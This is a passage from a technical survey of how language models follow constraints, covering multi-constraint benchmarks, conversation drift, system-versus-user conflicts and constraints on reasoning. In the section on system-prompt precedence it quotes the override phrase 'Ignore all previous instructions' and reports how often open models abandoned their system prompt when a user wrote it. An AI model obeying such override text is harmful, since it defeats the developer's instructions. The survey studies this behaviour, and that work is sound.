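where F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of correct answers after targeted, mismatched and general feedback. In arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself 91%, 89% and 73% of the time, which gives a score of 0.10. Qwen3-4B did so 94%, 93% and 92% of the time and scored 0.01. An extra instruction to consider whether the feedback was relevant hardly changed the scores.

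A teacher who practised on these pupils would learn that any correction works. Do and colleagues conclude that the models drop the misconception at the first sign of a correction and solve the problem with their own knowledge. The results fit this explanation, but the prompts gave only the pupil's wrong answer, so the models had to infer the misconception behind it. A prompt that described the faulty method and told the model to keep using it until someone explained borrowing would be a fairer test of whether models can keep to an explicit constraint.

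Training on examples of the desired behaviour raised the score by up to 0.56, so the same kind of model can learn to respond selectively. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to remove the knowledge from the model itself before teaching it again. The method is meant for lessons in which a human student learns by explaining a topic to a simulated novice. If the novice soon starts answering like an expert, the student may stop explaining and just accept its answers.

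Even a perfect Selective Flip Score would not prove that a simulation is realistic. Real pupils sometimes find their mistake as soon as they hear that an answer is wrong, and sometimes keep making it after a good explanation. Teachers in studies cited by *StudentSim* (2026) also found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. The best standard for the simulation is therefore a record of how real pupils of the intended level answered the same questions and responded to the same feedback.

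## Several constraints in one prompt

Most requests contain more than one constraint, and a model can keep to each of them most of the time and still rarely satisfy them all. If the failures are independent, breaking one constraint makes the model no more or less likely to break another. The probability of satisfying all k constraints is then the product of the separate probabilities:

P(all k) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k

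If a prompt sets eight constraints and each holds independently in 90% of outputs, all eight hold in only 0.9⁸ = 43% of outputs. For all eight to hold in 90% of outputs, each would have to hold in 98.7%.

Real constraints differ in difficulty. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues report how often GPT-4o satisfied single constraints. It included a title every time, included required keywords 98% of the time, left out forbidden keywords 95% of the time, used bullet points 88% of the time, and wrote the required number of paragraphs 87% of the time and of sentences 73% of the time. If failures are independent and each constraint stays as easy as it was alone, the model will satisfy all six in one prompt 52% of the time. Even if it always satisfied the other five, the sentence count would limit success to 73%.

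The share of outputs that satisfy every constraint can vary widely depending on how often failures occur together. Suppose a model satisfies each of eight constraints in 90% of outputs. If it always breaks all eight together, it satisfies them all in 90% of outputs. If it never breaks two in the same output, the failure rates add up to 80%, and only 20% of outputs satisfy everything. A tester therefore has to measure the all-constraints rate, because the single rates don't determine it.

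### From one constraint to twelve

In August 2026, Vasileva tested models on several constraints in one prompt with Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a benchmark of 36 constraint types that code can check. The types include an exact number of words, a ban on one letter, sentences whose first letters spell a word, and a logic puzzle with its answer in JSON. A program combined 1 to 12 constraints at random, shuffled their order and added a topic such as renewable energy. It discarded combinations with known conflicts, which made up about 32% of random draws with four constraints and 98% with twelve. Fifteen models answered 4,527 prompts once each, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

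Let s_ij be 1 if output i satisfies its j-th constraint and 0 if it doesn't. For m outputs with k constraints each,

per-constraint rate = (1/mk) Σ_i Σ_j s_ij

all-constraints rate = (1/m) Σ_i (s_i1 · s_i2 · … · s_ik)

An output with seven of eight constraints satisfied adds seven eighths of a point to the first sum and nothing to the second.

Averaged over the models, the per-constraint rate closely followed the curve

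72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each added constraint lowered it to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and its predictions for 9 to 12 were off by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The all-constraints rate fell much faster. With eight constraints, models satisfied each one 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time.

| Model | Per-constraint, k = 1 | Per-constraint, k = 8 | Per-constraint, all prompts | All-constraints, all prompts | All-constraints rate below half from |
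|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 constraints |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 66.3% | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 50.2% | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 24.5% | 35.6% | 23.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |
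| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 14.7% | 15.5% | 7.2% | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% reliability with three constraints or fewer. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 90% with a single constraint.

These numbers depend on how hard the constraints were, so they are not general limits on how many constraints a model can handle. Vasileva wanted constraints that would show a decline, so she adjusted them in a pilot run, aiming for models to satisfy each one 20% to 80% of the time. Models would do far better on a prompt with seven easy constraints, such as including a title and a bulleted list.

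### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so the all-constraints rate is roughly the product of the single rates. Her main evidence is the φ coefficient, which measures how strongly two yes-or-no outcomes are correlated:

φ = (P(both) − p₁p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

The coefficient φ is 0 when two constraints hold or fail independently and 1 when they always hold or fail together. Across 601 pairs of constraints, φ averaged 0.067, and 54% of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The largest values came from constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an exact sentence count and an acrostic had a φ of 0.50, because a text with the wrong number of sentences fails both.

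But the product rule underestimates the rate for eight constraints. It predicts 0.41⁸, or about 0.08%, while the measured rate was 5.7%, about 70 times as high.

Part of the gap comes from averaging over very different models. The rule gives 0.802⁸, or 17%, for GPT-5.5 and less than 1% for most of the others. The 15 separate predictions average 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for about three quarters of that.

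Differences between prompts probably explain little of the rest. If constraints are drawn at random, the product of their rates is on average no higher than the average rate raised to the eighth power, even though some prompts get mostly easy constraints and others mostly hard ones. The program's rejections could have raised that average by grouping constraints of similar difficulty, but when Vasileva divided the prompts into three groups by difficulty, the all-constraints rate fell to about 1.5% with 9 to 12 constraints in both the easiest and the hardest group.

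That leaves dependence between constraints within each output. Eight constraints form 28 pairs, so even a small correlation in each pair adds up. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067 within each model, the beta-binomial, a standard distribution for correlated outcomes, would predict 2.7% on average. The true correlations must be stronger for some models. The published φ for each pair is the median across models, so it hardly reflects a few models whose outputs tend to pass or fail all the constraints together.

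The same error appears in the number of constraints at which the all-constraints rate falls below half. The product rule predicts six for GPT-5.5 and four for Claude Opus 4.7, but the actual numbers were seven and six. Most pairs of constraints can fairly be described as nearly independent, which explains why the all-constraints rate falls so steeply, but this description is too rough to predict the rate itself.

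Vasileva also compares the measured rates with the product of the rates for individual constraints. The measured rates are 26 points higher with one constraint and 1 point higher with twelve. This comparison can't test whether constraints are independent, because the gap appears even when there is only one constraint. The 26-point gap arises because the individual rates are averages over all prompts, including those with twelve constraints. Vasileva calls the effect an artifact.

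### Outputs that fail as a whole

DeepSeek V4 Pro's per-constraint and all-constraints rates are both 22.4%. If both averages gave every prompt equal weight, each output must have satisfied either all of its constraints or none, as might happen if the failed outputs were empty or cut off.

The prompts told models to put their final text between two tags, but DeepSeek did so in only 73% of its responses. In the others, the checker scored everything the model had written, including its reasoning, so most constraints failed together. The models had only 4,096 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, except Claude Opus 4.7, which ranked second with 16,384 tokens but had ranked tenth with 4,096. When Vasileva later gave DeepSeek more tokens, it fell below half at five constraints instead of three. The ranking therefore partly reflects which models ran out of tokens.

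DeepSeek's two rates weight prompts differently, so their exact match is a coincidence. The per-constraint rate counts a prompt with twelve constraints twelve times, while the all-constraints rate counts every prompt once. Suppose a model satisfies the only constraint in one prompt and four of nine in another. Its per-constraint rate is 5/10 and its all-constraints rate is 1/2, even though the second output met some of its constraints. DeepSeek did worst on the prompts with many constraints, so this weighting lowered its per-constraint rate.

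Outputs that fail as a whole can also change how models rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its responses. It ranked 11th by per-constraint rate but third by all-constraints rate. Llama 3.1 405B always used the tags, and its failures were spread over many outputs. It met slightly more individual constraints than Gemini but met every constraint in less than a third as many prompts.

Refusals have a similar effect. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on possible prompts were refusals, compared with less than 1% for the Llama models. Of GPT-5.2's 493 failures to avoid a letter, 443 were refusals in which the explanation contained the letter. These refusals are weak evidence of how well the model can avoid a letter.

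### Which constraints suffer most

Adding constraints affects some types much more than others:

| Constraint | Compliance rate alone | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| First letters of the sentences spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| Last word of each sentence opens the next | 86% | 30% |
| Bulleted list of a given length | 99% | 67% |
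| Required words | 98% | 80% |
| No digits | 99% | 83% |
| One forbidden word | 98% | 90% |

For each constraint, Vasileva divides the rate at which models follow it in a prompt with k constraints by the rate when it is the only constraint, and measures how fast this share falls as constraints are added. The share fell by about 7.3 percentage points per added constraint for structural constraints and about 3.6 for constraints on particular words or letters, a ratio of 2.0 (95% interval 1.9 to 2.3).

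Her explanation is that some constraints require the model to keep track of something throughout the text, while others need only one decision. To measure this, she subtracts the pass rate from an average graded score, in which 48 words for a target of 50 earn 0.96. A large difference means outputs often come close but fail. Pass rates tended to decline faster for constraints with a large difference, with a rank correlation of −0.58 between the difference and the slope. The ban on a letter is a clear exception. Its difference was 49 points, yet it kept about 95% of its pass rate with eight or more constraints. The measure also depends on how each checker awards partial credit, so it is only indirect evidence about tracking.

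Combinations of constraints may also be harder to satisfy, for people as well as models, because fewer texts fit them. Many essays have exactly 50 words, but very few also repeat no words and make each sentence longer than the last. Vasileva shows that prompts with many constraints did not contain harder individual constraints, but this doesn't rule out the explanation. It may especially affect structural constraints, because many of the other constraints also restrict the sentences. A comparison with human writers would help test this, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

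Some prompts that the program accepted as possible later turned out to be impossible to satisfy (387 of 4,470, judging by the totals). The main results exclude them, but others like them may remain, most likely among the prompts with many constraints.

Checker errors compound just as model errors do. If each of eight checks wrongly fails 2% of correct texts, a perfect model will score 0.98⁸, or about 85%. Vasileva had Claude Opus 4.6 review a sample of near misses and fixed most of the faults it found, such as a program that counted the rows of a table as sentences. One fault remained in the final results. In about 27% of the sampled failures on a puzzle about ordering items, the model had the right order but the checker could not read its list.

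### Hundreds of keywords

A prompt can also contain far more constraints if each is simple. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on IFScale, a benchmark that asks for a business report including between 10 and 500 given words. The words came from US companies' annual filings, and each model wrote five reports for each number of required words.

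| Words requested | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | o3, high effort | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 49.0% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| 250 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 97.8% | 84.8% |
| 500 | 8.5% | 15.4% | 62.8% | 68.9% |

These are per-constraint rates. With 250 required words, o3's 97.8% means the average report omitted five or six. If the omissions were independent, only about 0.4% of reports would contain every word. The rates also exclude some failures, because the researchers repeated a request whenever a model refused, listed the words or wrote an incoherent report.

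Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three kinds of decline. Models like o3 stay nearly perfect up to some point and then drop, models like GPT-4.1 decline steadily, and models like Claude 3.5 Haiku fall quickly and level off. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 43 words from a list of 100 required words, 42 from a list of 250 and 43 from a list of 500, and took 10 to 12 seconds each time. It seems to have written a report of ordinary length and fitted in as many of the words as it could. That would explain its decline, because a longer list lowers the percentage even if the report stays the same.

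Length also affected the stronger models. When given 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so about every third word would have had to be on the list. A model judge rated its reports as much less coherent than those with fewer required words. For most models, coherence fell only slightly or not at all.

When models missed a word from the list, they usually left it out completely and only sometimes used a related form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". They missed words late in the list more often. At 100 words, GPT-4.1 mini missed 3.4 times as many from the last third of the list as from the first third. This bias was usually strongest at 150 to 200 words and weakened when models missed words throughout the list. Vasileva found no consistent effect of position with up to twelve constraints, so order probably matters little in a short list of such constraints.

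The 2025 limits are already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a rerun of IFScale on 2026 models, which could handle about ten times as many constraints. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, published this as a blog post without peer review, but a gain this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

GPT-5.5's limit of six or seven constraints is consistent with this, because including a word takes one decision and rarely makes it harder to include another. The number of instructions a model can follow therefore depends on which constraints are combined, so a tester has to ask about a particular mix.

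### Constraints from business writing

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, published in January 2026, uses constraints that a company might set. In its benchmark, MOSAIC, five models write marketing emails, product reviews, help pages or internal memos about eight products. Each of the 4,000 prompts has 1 to 20 constraints from a set of 21. Some are about format, such as short paragraphs or JSON output, and others are about content, such as giving a reason for every claim. The researchers balanced the sample so that each constraint appears about equally often in lists of every length and, as far as possible, at every position.

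This makes it possible to compare constraints independently of their positions. Compliance varied with the type, number and position of the constraints. Some models did better on constraints near the start of the list and others on those near the end. This differs from Vasileva's result, perhaps because MOSAIC has longer lists and less clear-cut constraints.

MOSAIC also measures how often a model satisfies both constraints in a given pair. A tester can compare this rate with the product of the two constraints' individual rates to find constraints that help or hinder each other, and the study found pairs of both kinds.

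*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* calculates "prompt-level" accuracy by dividing the number of satisfied constraints by the total for each response, then averaging the results. The name is misleading because "prompt-level" accuracy usually means the all-constraints rate. The paper also describes the measure as an estimate of how many perfect responses to expect, but if every response satisfied 19 of 20 constraints, the measure would be 95% and the all-constraints rate zero.

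The longest lists may also contain conflicts. One constraint requires a body of two or three paragraphs, and another requires a body organised into lists with dashes. If constraints are selected at random, about 90% of prompts with 20 constraints will contain both. A model could perhaps satisfy both by using lists within paragraphs, but a writer would reasonably ask which was meant.

Systems that let a model act as an agent often use long instructions. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on such instructions, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and found that models rarely followed the very long ones perfectly. Agents also have to keep to such constraints over many steps.

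### Constraints that cannot all be met

Some prompts contain constraints that can't all be met, such as including "telephone" and leaving out the letter "e". Vasileva's benchmark has 444 of these prompts. They also test the checkers, since any output that passed every check would reveal a fault in them. None of the outputs passed.

In some of these prompts, two constraints contradict each other. The table compares how often models met each of the two with how often they met it when it was the only constraint in a prompt that was possible to satisfy.

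| Satisfied more often | In conflict | Alone | Satisfied less often | In conflict | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required words | 73–100% | 98% | No use of a given letter | 0–7% | 47% |
| No digits | 84–91% | 99% | Numbers with a given sum | 0% | 49% |
| Alternating short and long sentences | 56% | 87% | Sentence lengths that only rise or only fall | 7% | 52% |
| Last word of each sentence opens the next | 62% | 86% | No repeated words | 2% | 47% |
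| Animals in the right order, all with an "r" | 33% | 65% | No letter "r" | 7% | 47% |

Vasileva derives several rules from such results, for instance that models are more likely to include a named word than to avoid a letter, and more likely to obey a ban on digits than a request for numbers. For the last two pairs, she suggests that a model keeps to the constraint it has put more effort into, but notes that she tested each pair with three prompts.

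In all five pairs, the constraint that models kept was the one they satisfied more often on its own. This difference in difficulty could explain the results more simply than a preference would. Models break a ban on a letter about half the time even without a conflict, so their low compliance with it here needn't reflect a choice. To show a preference, a test would have to pair constraints that models satisfy equally often alone.

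Most of the 444 prompts contained many constraints that could not all be met at once. Models then followed the easy ones. They avoided a single forbidden word in at least 90% of cases but met an exact character count in at most 7%. If one constraint in an impossible prompt, such as a safety rule, matters more than the others, whether a model follows it may therefore depend on how easy it is to follow.

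### Noticing a conflict and reporting it

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can detect contradictory constraints in a prompt and whether they tell the user. Without a warning, someone who receives a plausible email may not realise that it ignores half of a contradictory request. The researchers started with 100 requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, each with six kinds of constraint. To create a conflict, they added a constraint at the end that contradicted an earlier one. One email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

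The better models usually recognised a conflict when asked directly whether a prompt contained one. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. About half of the prompts had a conflict, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored about 67%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored exactly 88.5% on several types of conflict, each tested with 100 contradictory prompts and a shared set of 100 clean ones. A model would get this score if it found all 100 conflicts and also reported 26 that weren't there. Some of the 26 may have been real conflicts that the annotators missed, but the model's main problem seems to have been false alarms.

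Conflicts between different kinds of constraint, such as a required phrase that doesn't fit the required tone, were harder to detect than conflicts within one kind. GPT-4o averaged 78.3% on conflicts between kinds and 88.3% on conflicts within one kind.

Models seldom mentioned a conflict when the prompt only asked for the text. With one or two conflicts in the prompt, GPT-4o wrote a response without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user about conflicts most often of the 18 models, in 45% of cases, which included 36% where it asked for clarification and 9% where it resolved the conflict itself and explained how. GPT-4o and the Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when a prompt contained more of them.

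The difference between the two tests doesn't prove that models detect conflicts without reporting them. The detection prompt contains a yes-or-no question about conflicts, while the writing prompt gives no reason to check for them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

If a compliance test includes contradictory prompts, by design or by accident, it should record requests for clarification as a separate outcome. Otherwise, a checker scores a model that points out the contradiction no higher than one that silently ignores half of the request, even though pointing it out is usually more useful. A request for clarification should count as a failure only when the constraints are compatible.

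## Constraints that must hold through a conversation or through the model's reasoning

A chat model's input usually begins with a system prompt, which a developer writes and users normally don't see. It might say "Always reply in French". The user and the model then take turns writing messages, and many models write out their reasoning before they reply. For every reply, the model rereads the system prompt and all earlier messages, so a constraint stated once stays in the input unless the conversation exceeds the model's limit on input length.

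People often state a constraint in one place and expect it to hold in others. "Always reply in French" applies to every reply, but "at most 100 words" in the third message could apply only to the next reply or to all later ones. Neither instruction makes clear whether it covers the model's written reasoning. The tester should decide what each constraint covers before sampling, and remove the reasoning before scoring if only the reply has to comply.

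### Several turns, one scored reply

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which users state constraints at different points. One part of the benchmark has 1,245 conversations, each with four to ten user turns and one to three constraints from IFBench that code can check. The first constraint is always in the opening message. The other part has 1,471 tasks with an average of 6.8 requirements each, such as keeping to the character of a tour guide. About a third of these tasks have a system prompt. Model judges score most of the requirements, and the results average the scores of three judges.

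The benchmark scores only the last reply, which must satisfy every constraint in the conversation. The earlier replies are fixed text that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote when Xu and colleagues built the benchmark. They kept a task only if the model that wrote its earlier replies satisfied all the constraints in at least one of eight attempts.

| | Part scored by code | Part scored mostly by judges |
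|---|---|---|
| All constraints satisfied, best model | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| All constraints satisfied, average | 25.1% | 64.5% |
| All constraints satisfied, lowest model | 11.9% (Qwen3 32B) | 53.0% (Qwen3.5 4B) |
| Single constraints satisfied, average | 37.5% | 90.6% |

The ranking partly reflects which models had reasoning turned on. The Claude and Gemini models reasoned before replying, while all the open models except GPT-OSS 120B had reasoning turned off. In a separate run, reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% on the part scored by code, which would have put it second. However, *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that reasoning can also lower compliance, based on tests of 15 models on other instruction-following benchmarks.

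On the part scored by code, models on average fully satisfied 33.4% of the tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three. This resembles the decline within a single prompt. The share of individual constraints satisfied stayed between 33% and 40%, so Xu and colleagues conclude that extra constraints don't make each one harder. But their selection of tasks could have hidden such an effect, because a task with three constraints was kept only if a strong model could satisfy all three at once, which favours easier constraints.

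Conversation length had no measurable effect on the share of models that solved a task. The share rose by 0.53 percentage points with each extra user turn, with a standard error of 0.46. The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to +1.4 points per turn, so the share is unlikely to fall by more than two or three points between four turns and ten. Models also satisfied constraints from the opening message as often as those from just before the last reply.

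Forgetting is a poor explanation for many of these results, as one published failure shows. A user asked for a poem in which the last word of each sentence opens the next, then asked for a revision without repeating the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 linked two pairs of sentences correctly but ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so it was clearly still applying the rule and got one word wrong.

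A failure from the other part is harder to classify. The system prompt tells the model to act as a social media adviser whose knowledge of trends ends in early 2023, and to admit this when asked about later trends. The user asks for the best hashtags in June 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Pro presents its advice as completely up to date. The model may have lost track of the rule or given priority to the user's request.

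### Drift in longer conversations

Earlier research found that models do follow a system prompt less reliably as a conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. For example, one might have to be joyful while the other always had to reply in French. To measure compliance at a given round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the answer from 0 to 1 with code.

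Across 200 pairs of system prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k did better, but its adherence still fell by about 10%. Both models are long out of date. The test was also harder than most conversations because the partner wrote in a contrasting style, which gave the model more and more text in that style to imitate.

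Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to the system prompt fades. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within a reply but dropped from one turn to the next. To test this on the 70B model, they raised the share from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. For k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its system prompt better, but the change lowered its score on a general knowledge test. This shows that more attention helps, but it doesn't prove that fading attention caused the drift.

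*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) also reports evidence of drift, from simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models, ten of them open. The constraints came from real users' chats, and each turn contained a new everyday question. A model judge scored every reply, and a reply counted as a success only if it satisfied all the constraints in force at that point.

| How the constraints arrive | Average fall in compliance, first to last reply |
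|---|---|
| One in the first message | 26% |
| Three in the first message | 38% |
| One in the first message, two more added later | 63% |
| Added and replaced at random | 27% |

Part of the 63% reflects the added constraints rather than drift, because those conversations begin with one constraint and end with three. But with three constraints in force, models did worse when the constraints were added one at a time than when all three were there from the start.

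When a conversation became too long for a model, the software dropped the oldest messages, possibly including the constraint. This may explain part of the fall in compliance with a single constraint, but it can't explain the fall in another condition, where a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Average compliance returned to its initial level at each replacement and then fell again, often faster than at the start of the conversation. This is the clearest evidence of drift, because only one constraint was ever in force and it was always recent.

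Canaverde and colleagues also checked their judge on replies already known to comply or not. It wrongly failed 11.5% of compliant replies and wrongly passed only 0.7% of violations. The reported compliance rates are therefore probably too low. But the judge scored each reply separately, so its errors can't explain the decline unless later replies were harder to judge.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% when a conversation had one constraint or when constraints were replaced or changed at random. It lost 25% when three constraints applied from the start and 40% when constraints accumulated.

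### Can both results be right?

Xu and colleagues suggest that conversations much longer than ten turns may give different results. But length alone can't explain why the two studies' results differ, because compliance in SEQUOR also fell within the five or ten turns between replacements.

A more likely reason is that the models in SEQUOR continued from their own replies, so once a model broke the constraint, its input contained a bad example. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote the earlier replies. All of those in the conversation about the poem follow the rules, so the model being tested had good examples to copy.

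An invented case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model keeps to a constraint 95% of the time after a compliant reply but only 20% of the time after a violation. If p_t is its compliance rate at reply t, then

p_{t+1} = 0.95·p_t + 0.20·(1 − p_t).

The rate falls from 95% to 81% by the tenth reply. A test that always supplies compliant earlier replies would measure 95% at every conversation length. That measurement would be correct, but it wouldn't show the decline a user experiences.

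This explanation fits the two studies, but neither tested it. The studies also differ in their models, constraints and scoring, any of which could contribute to the gap. A direct test would run the same conversations twice, once with the model's own replies and once with compliant replies written in advance. Until someone does this, a tester who wants to know how a chatbot will do in long conversations should let it write all its own replies and score every one.

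### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Developers generally assume that the system prompt takes precedence over the user. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested this on eight open models with 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as JSON against plain English or English against Spanish. They tried every pair in both directions, with 50 tasks and 25 combinations of wording.

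When the system prompt and the user gave opposite constraints, compliance with the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96% across models. The difficulty of the constraints can't explain the low rates, because every model complied at least 94% of the time when the prompt contained only one of them.

A model might also favour one instruction because of its content or position, whoever wrote it. As a control, Balp-Straffon and colleagues put both instructions into the user's message. Their System Authority Delta subtracts the rate at which the model follows an instruction there from the rate at which it follows the same instruction in the system prompt:

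| Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |

Moving an instruction into the system prompt made it weaker for the last three models. Gemma 3 27B has no separate system prompt, and its software adds the text to the user's message, which probably explains the value near zero.

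A system prompt that claimed absolute priority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. When the user wrote "Ignore all previous instructions", both Llama models followed the system prompt in at most 2% of cases. Gemma 3 27B commented on the contradiction in 34% of its replies, compared with 0.4% for Qwen2.5 7B.

These results cover open models and constraints on form. They don't show how the strongest commercial models behave, or what any of these models would do if the system prompt contained a safety rule.

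### Predicting and changing the winner

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained a linear classifier on this activity to predict which of the two conflicting instructions the model would follow. It was right 97% of the time, averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier given only the pair of constraints, their direction and the wording reached 80%, so the internal activity added 17 percentage points.

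Similar classifiers reached 95% for Qwen2.5 7B and 93% for gpt-oss-20b, but these figures are weaker evidence that the outcome is determined in advance. The Qwen figure comes from the last token of the reply, when the text already shows which instruction the model followed, and the gpt-oss-20b figure comes from the first token.

To change the outcome, the researchers trained a classifier for each of four conflicts, averaged the directions in the model's activity that the classifiers used, and shifted the activity along that average. This raised the share of coherent replies in which Llama 3.1 8B complied with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 16%, so a signal that predicts a choice well may not be useful for controlling it.

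The 53% may be too high. In one example at a lower strength, the system prompt asked for the present tense and the user asked for the past. The altered model used the future tense, telling someone on a tight budget that they "will not be able to cook meals from scratch". The checker counted this as following the system prompt because it looked mainly for past-tense verbs and found none. The gain was also uneven across the eight combinations (four conflicts, each tested in both directions), and two of them hardly responded.

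### Constraints on the written reasoning

Some constraints apply to the reasoning itself. A user may want to read it in their own language, for example, or keep it short to save money. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense. It left out closed models because their full reasoning wasn't available.

Each question came with one of six instructions: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a fixed disclaimer, write in JSON, use only capitals, or use no commas. In one version, the instruction applied to the reasoning the model writes before its answer. In the other, the model had to explain its steps in the answer and follow the instruction there, so the comparison is between similar kinds of text.

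The models followed instructions 57.3% of the time in their answers but only 15.6% of the time in their reasoning. Qwen3-235B, the best at following instructions in its answers, did so 78.7% of the time there and 25.0% of the time in its reasoning. No model produced reasoning in JSON or all capitals, although GPT-OSS 120B managed JSON in 75% of its answers.

The prompt's wording could explain part of the gap, because it told the models to format "your reasoning", which a model might take to mean the explanation it gives the user. But DeepSeek-R1 followed every language instruction in its reasoning, so at least one model could apply such an instruction in the right place.

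Even the 15.6% includes some compliance by chance. Every model followed more than 27% of the language instructions, but 14 of the 52 (27%) asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would do about as well as the weakest one. The word limit was the length that GPT-OSS 120B stayed under 20% of the time without any instruction, so a rate of 20% would show no effect for that model. The other models usually wrote longer reasoning and would meet the limit less often by chance.

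Kwon and colleagues report that models complied less in their reasoning when questions were harder. For each model, they compared accuracy with compliance across five question sources and found an average correlation of 0.78. Five data points per model are very few to support this claim, although the correlation stayed positive after they controlled for reasoning length.

The low rates may result from training, which often rewards reasoning models for correct answers with little regard for how they reach them. A small experiment suggests that training can also improve compliance. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B on 238 examples of reasoning that they had edited to follow the instructions, and compliance in the model's reasoning rose from 11% to 27%. With 715 more examples, compliance reached 44%, but the model's accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 68%.

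## Getting models to keep to constraints

The remedies differ mainly in how much access to the model they require. Anyone who can send a prompt can add to it or ask again. Constrained decoding requires control over how the system samples tokens, while training and steering usually require the model's weights. Testers usually do best to start with the remedies that are easiest to apply, though for some constraints only a harder one works.

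### Adding to the prompt

Lu and colleagues tried three additions on seven of their style prompts, one for each style feature. Before the request, they put either a definition of the style as worded for the raters, a good example response, or an example followed by an explanation of why it was right. All three raised text-davinci-002's average rating, but mainly because its humorous passages improved. With only seven prompts, a 1.5-point rise in one prompt's rating raises the average by 0.21 even if the others stay the same.

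This result does not fully support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that extra information in the prompt consistently improves performance. Extra information may help most when a model misunderstands the request. The model had tended to write about humour instead of being funny, and an example shows the difference. But a model can also copy what it is given, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it imitated product reviewers.

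Asking for a plan did not help with prompts that contained many constraints. Vasileva told Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan before writing, and compared the results with a control that had the same token budget but no such instruction. For k constraints, the per-constraint rates followed these curves:

without a plan: 93.0% × 0.948^(k−1)
with a plan: 90.2% × 0.952^(k−1)

At eight constraints, they give 64.0% and 63.9%. GPT-5.5's all-constraints rate fell below half at seven constraints with the plan and at eight without it. Two of the models always wrote the plan and the third did so 56% of the time, so they can't simply have ignored the instruction. However, this was only one planning prompt, and a model that already reasons before answering may gain little from being asked to plan.

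The larger token budget reduced the drop in DeepSeek's per-constraint rate with each added constraint from about 27% to about 12%. A tester should therefore check whether failed outputs ran out of tokens before trying anything more elaborate.

### Trying again

If each attempt complies with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of N attempts complies is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

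If each output independently has a probability p = 0.3 of complying, the chance that at least one of N = 5 outputs complies is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A program that stops at the first compliant output, or after five attempts, would make 2.8 attempts on average.

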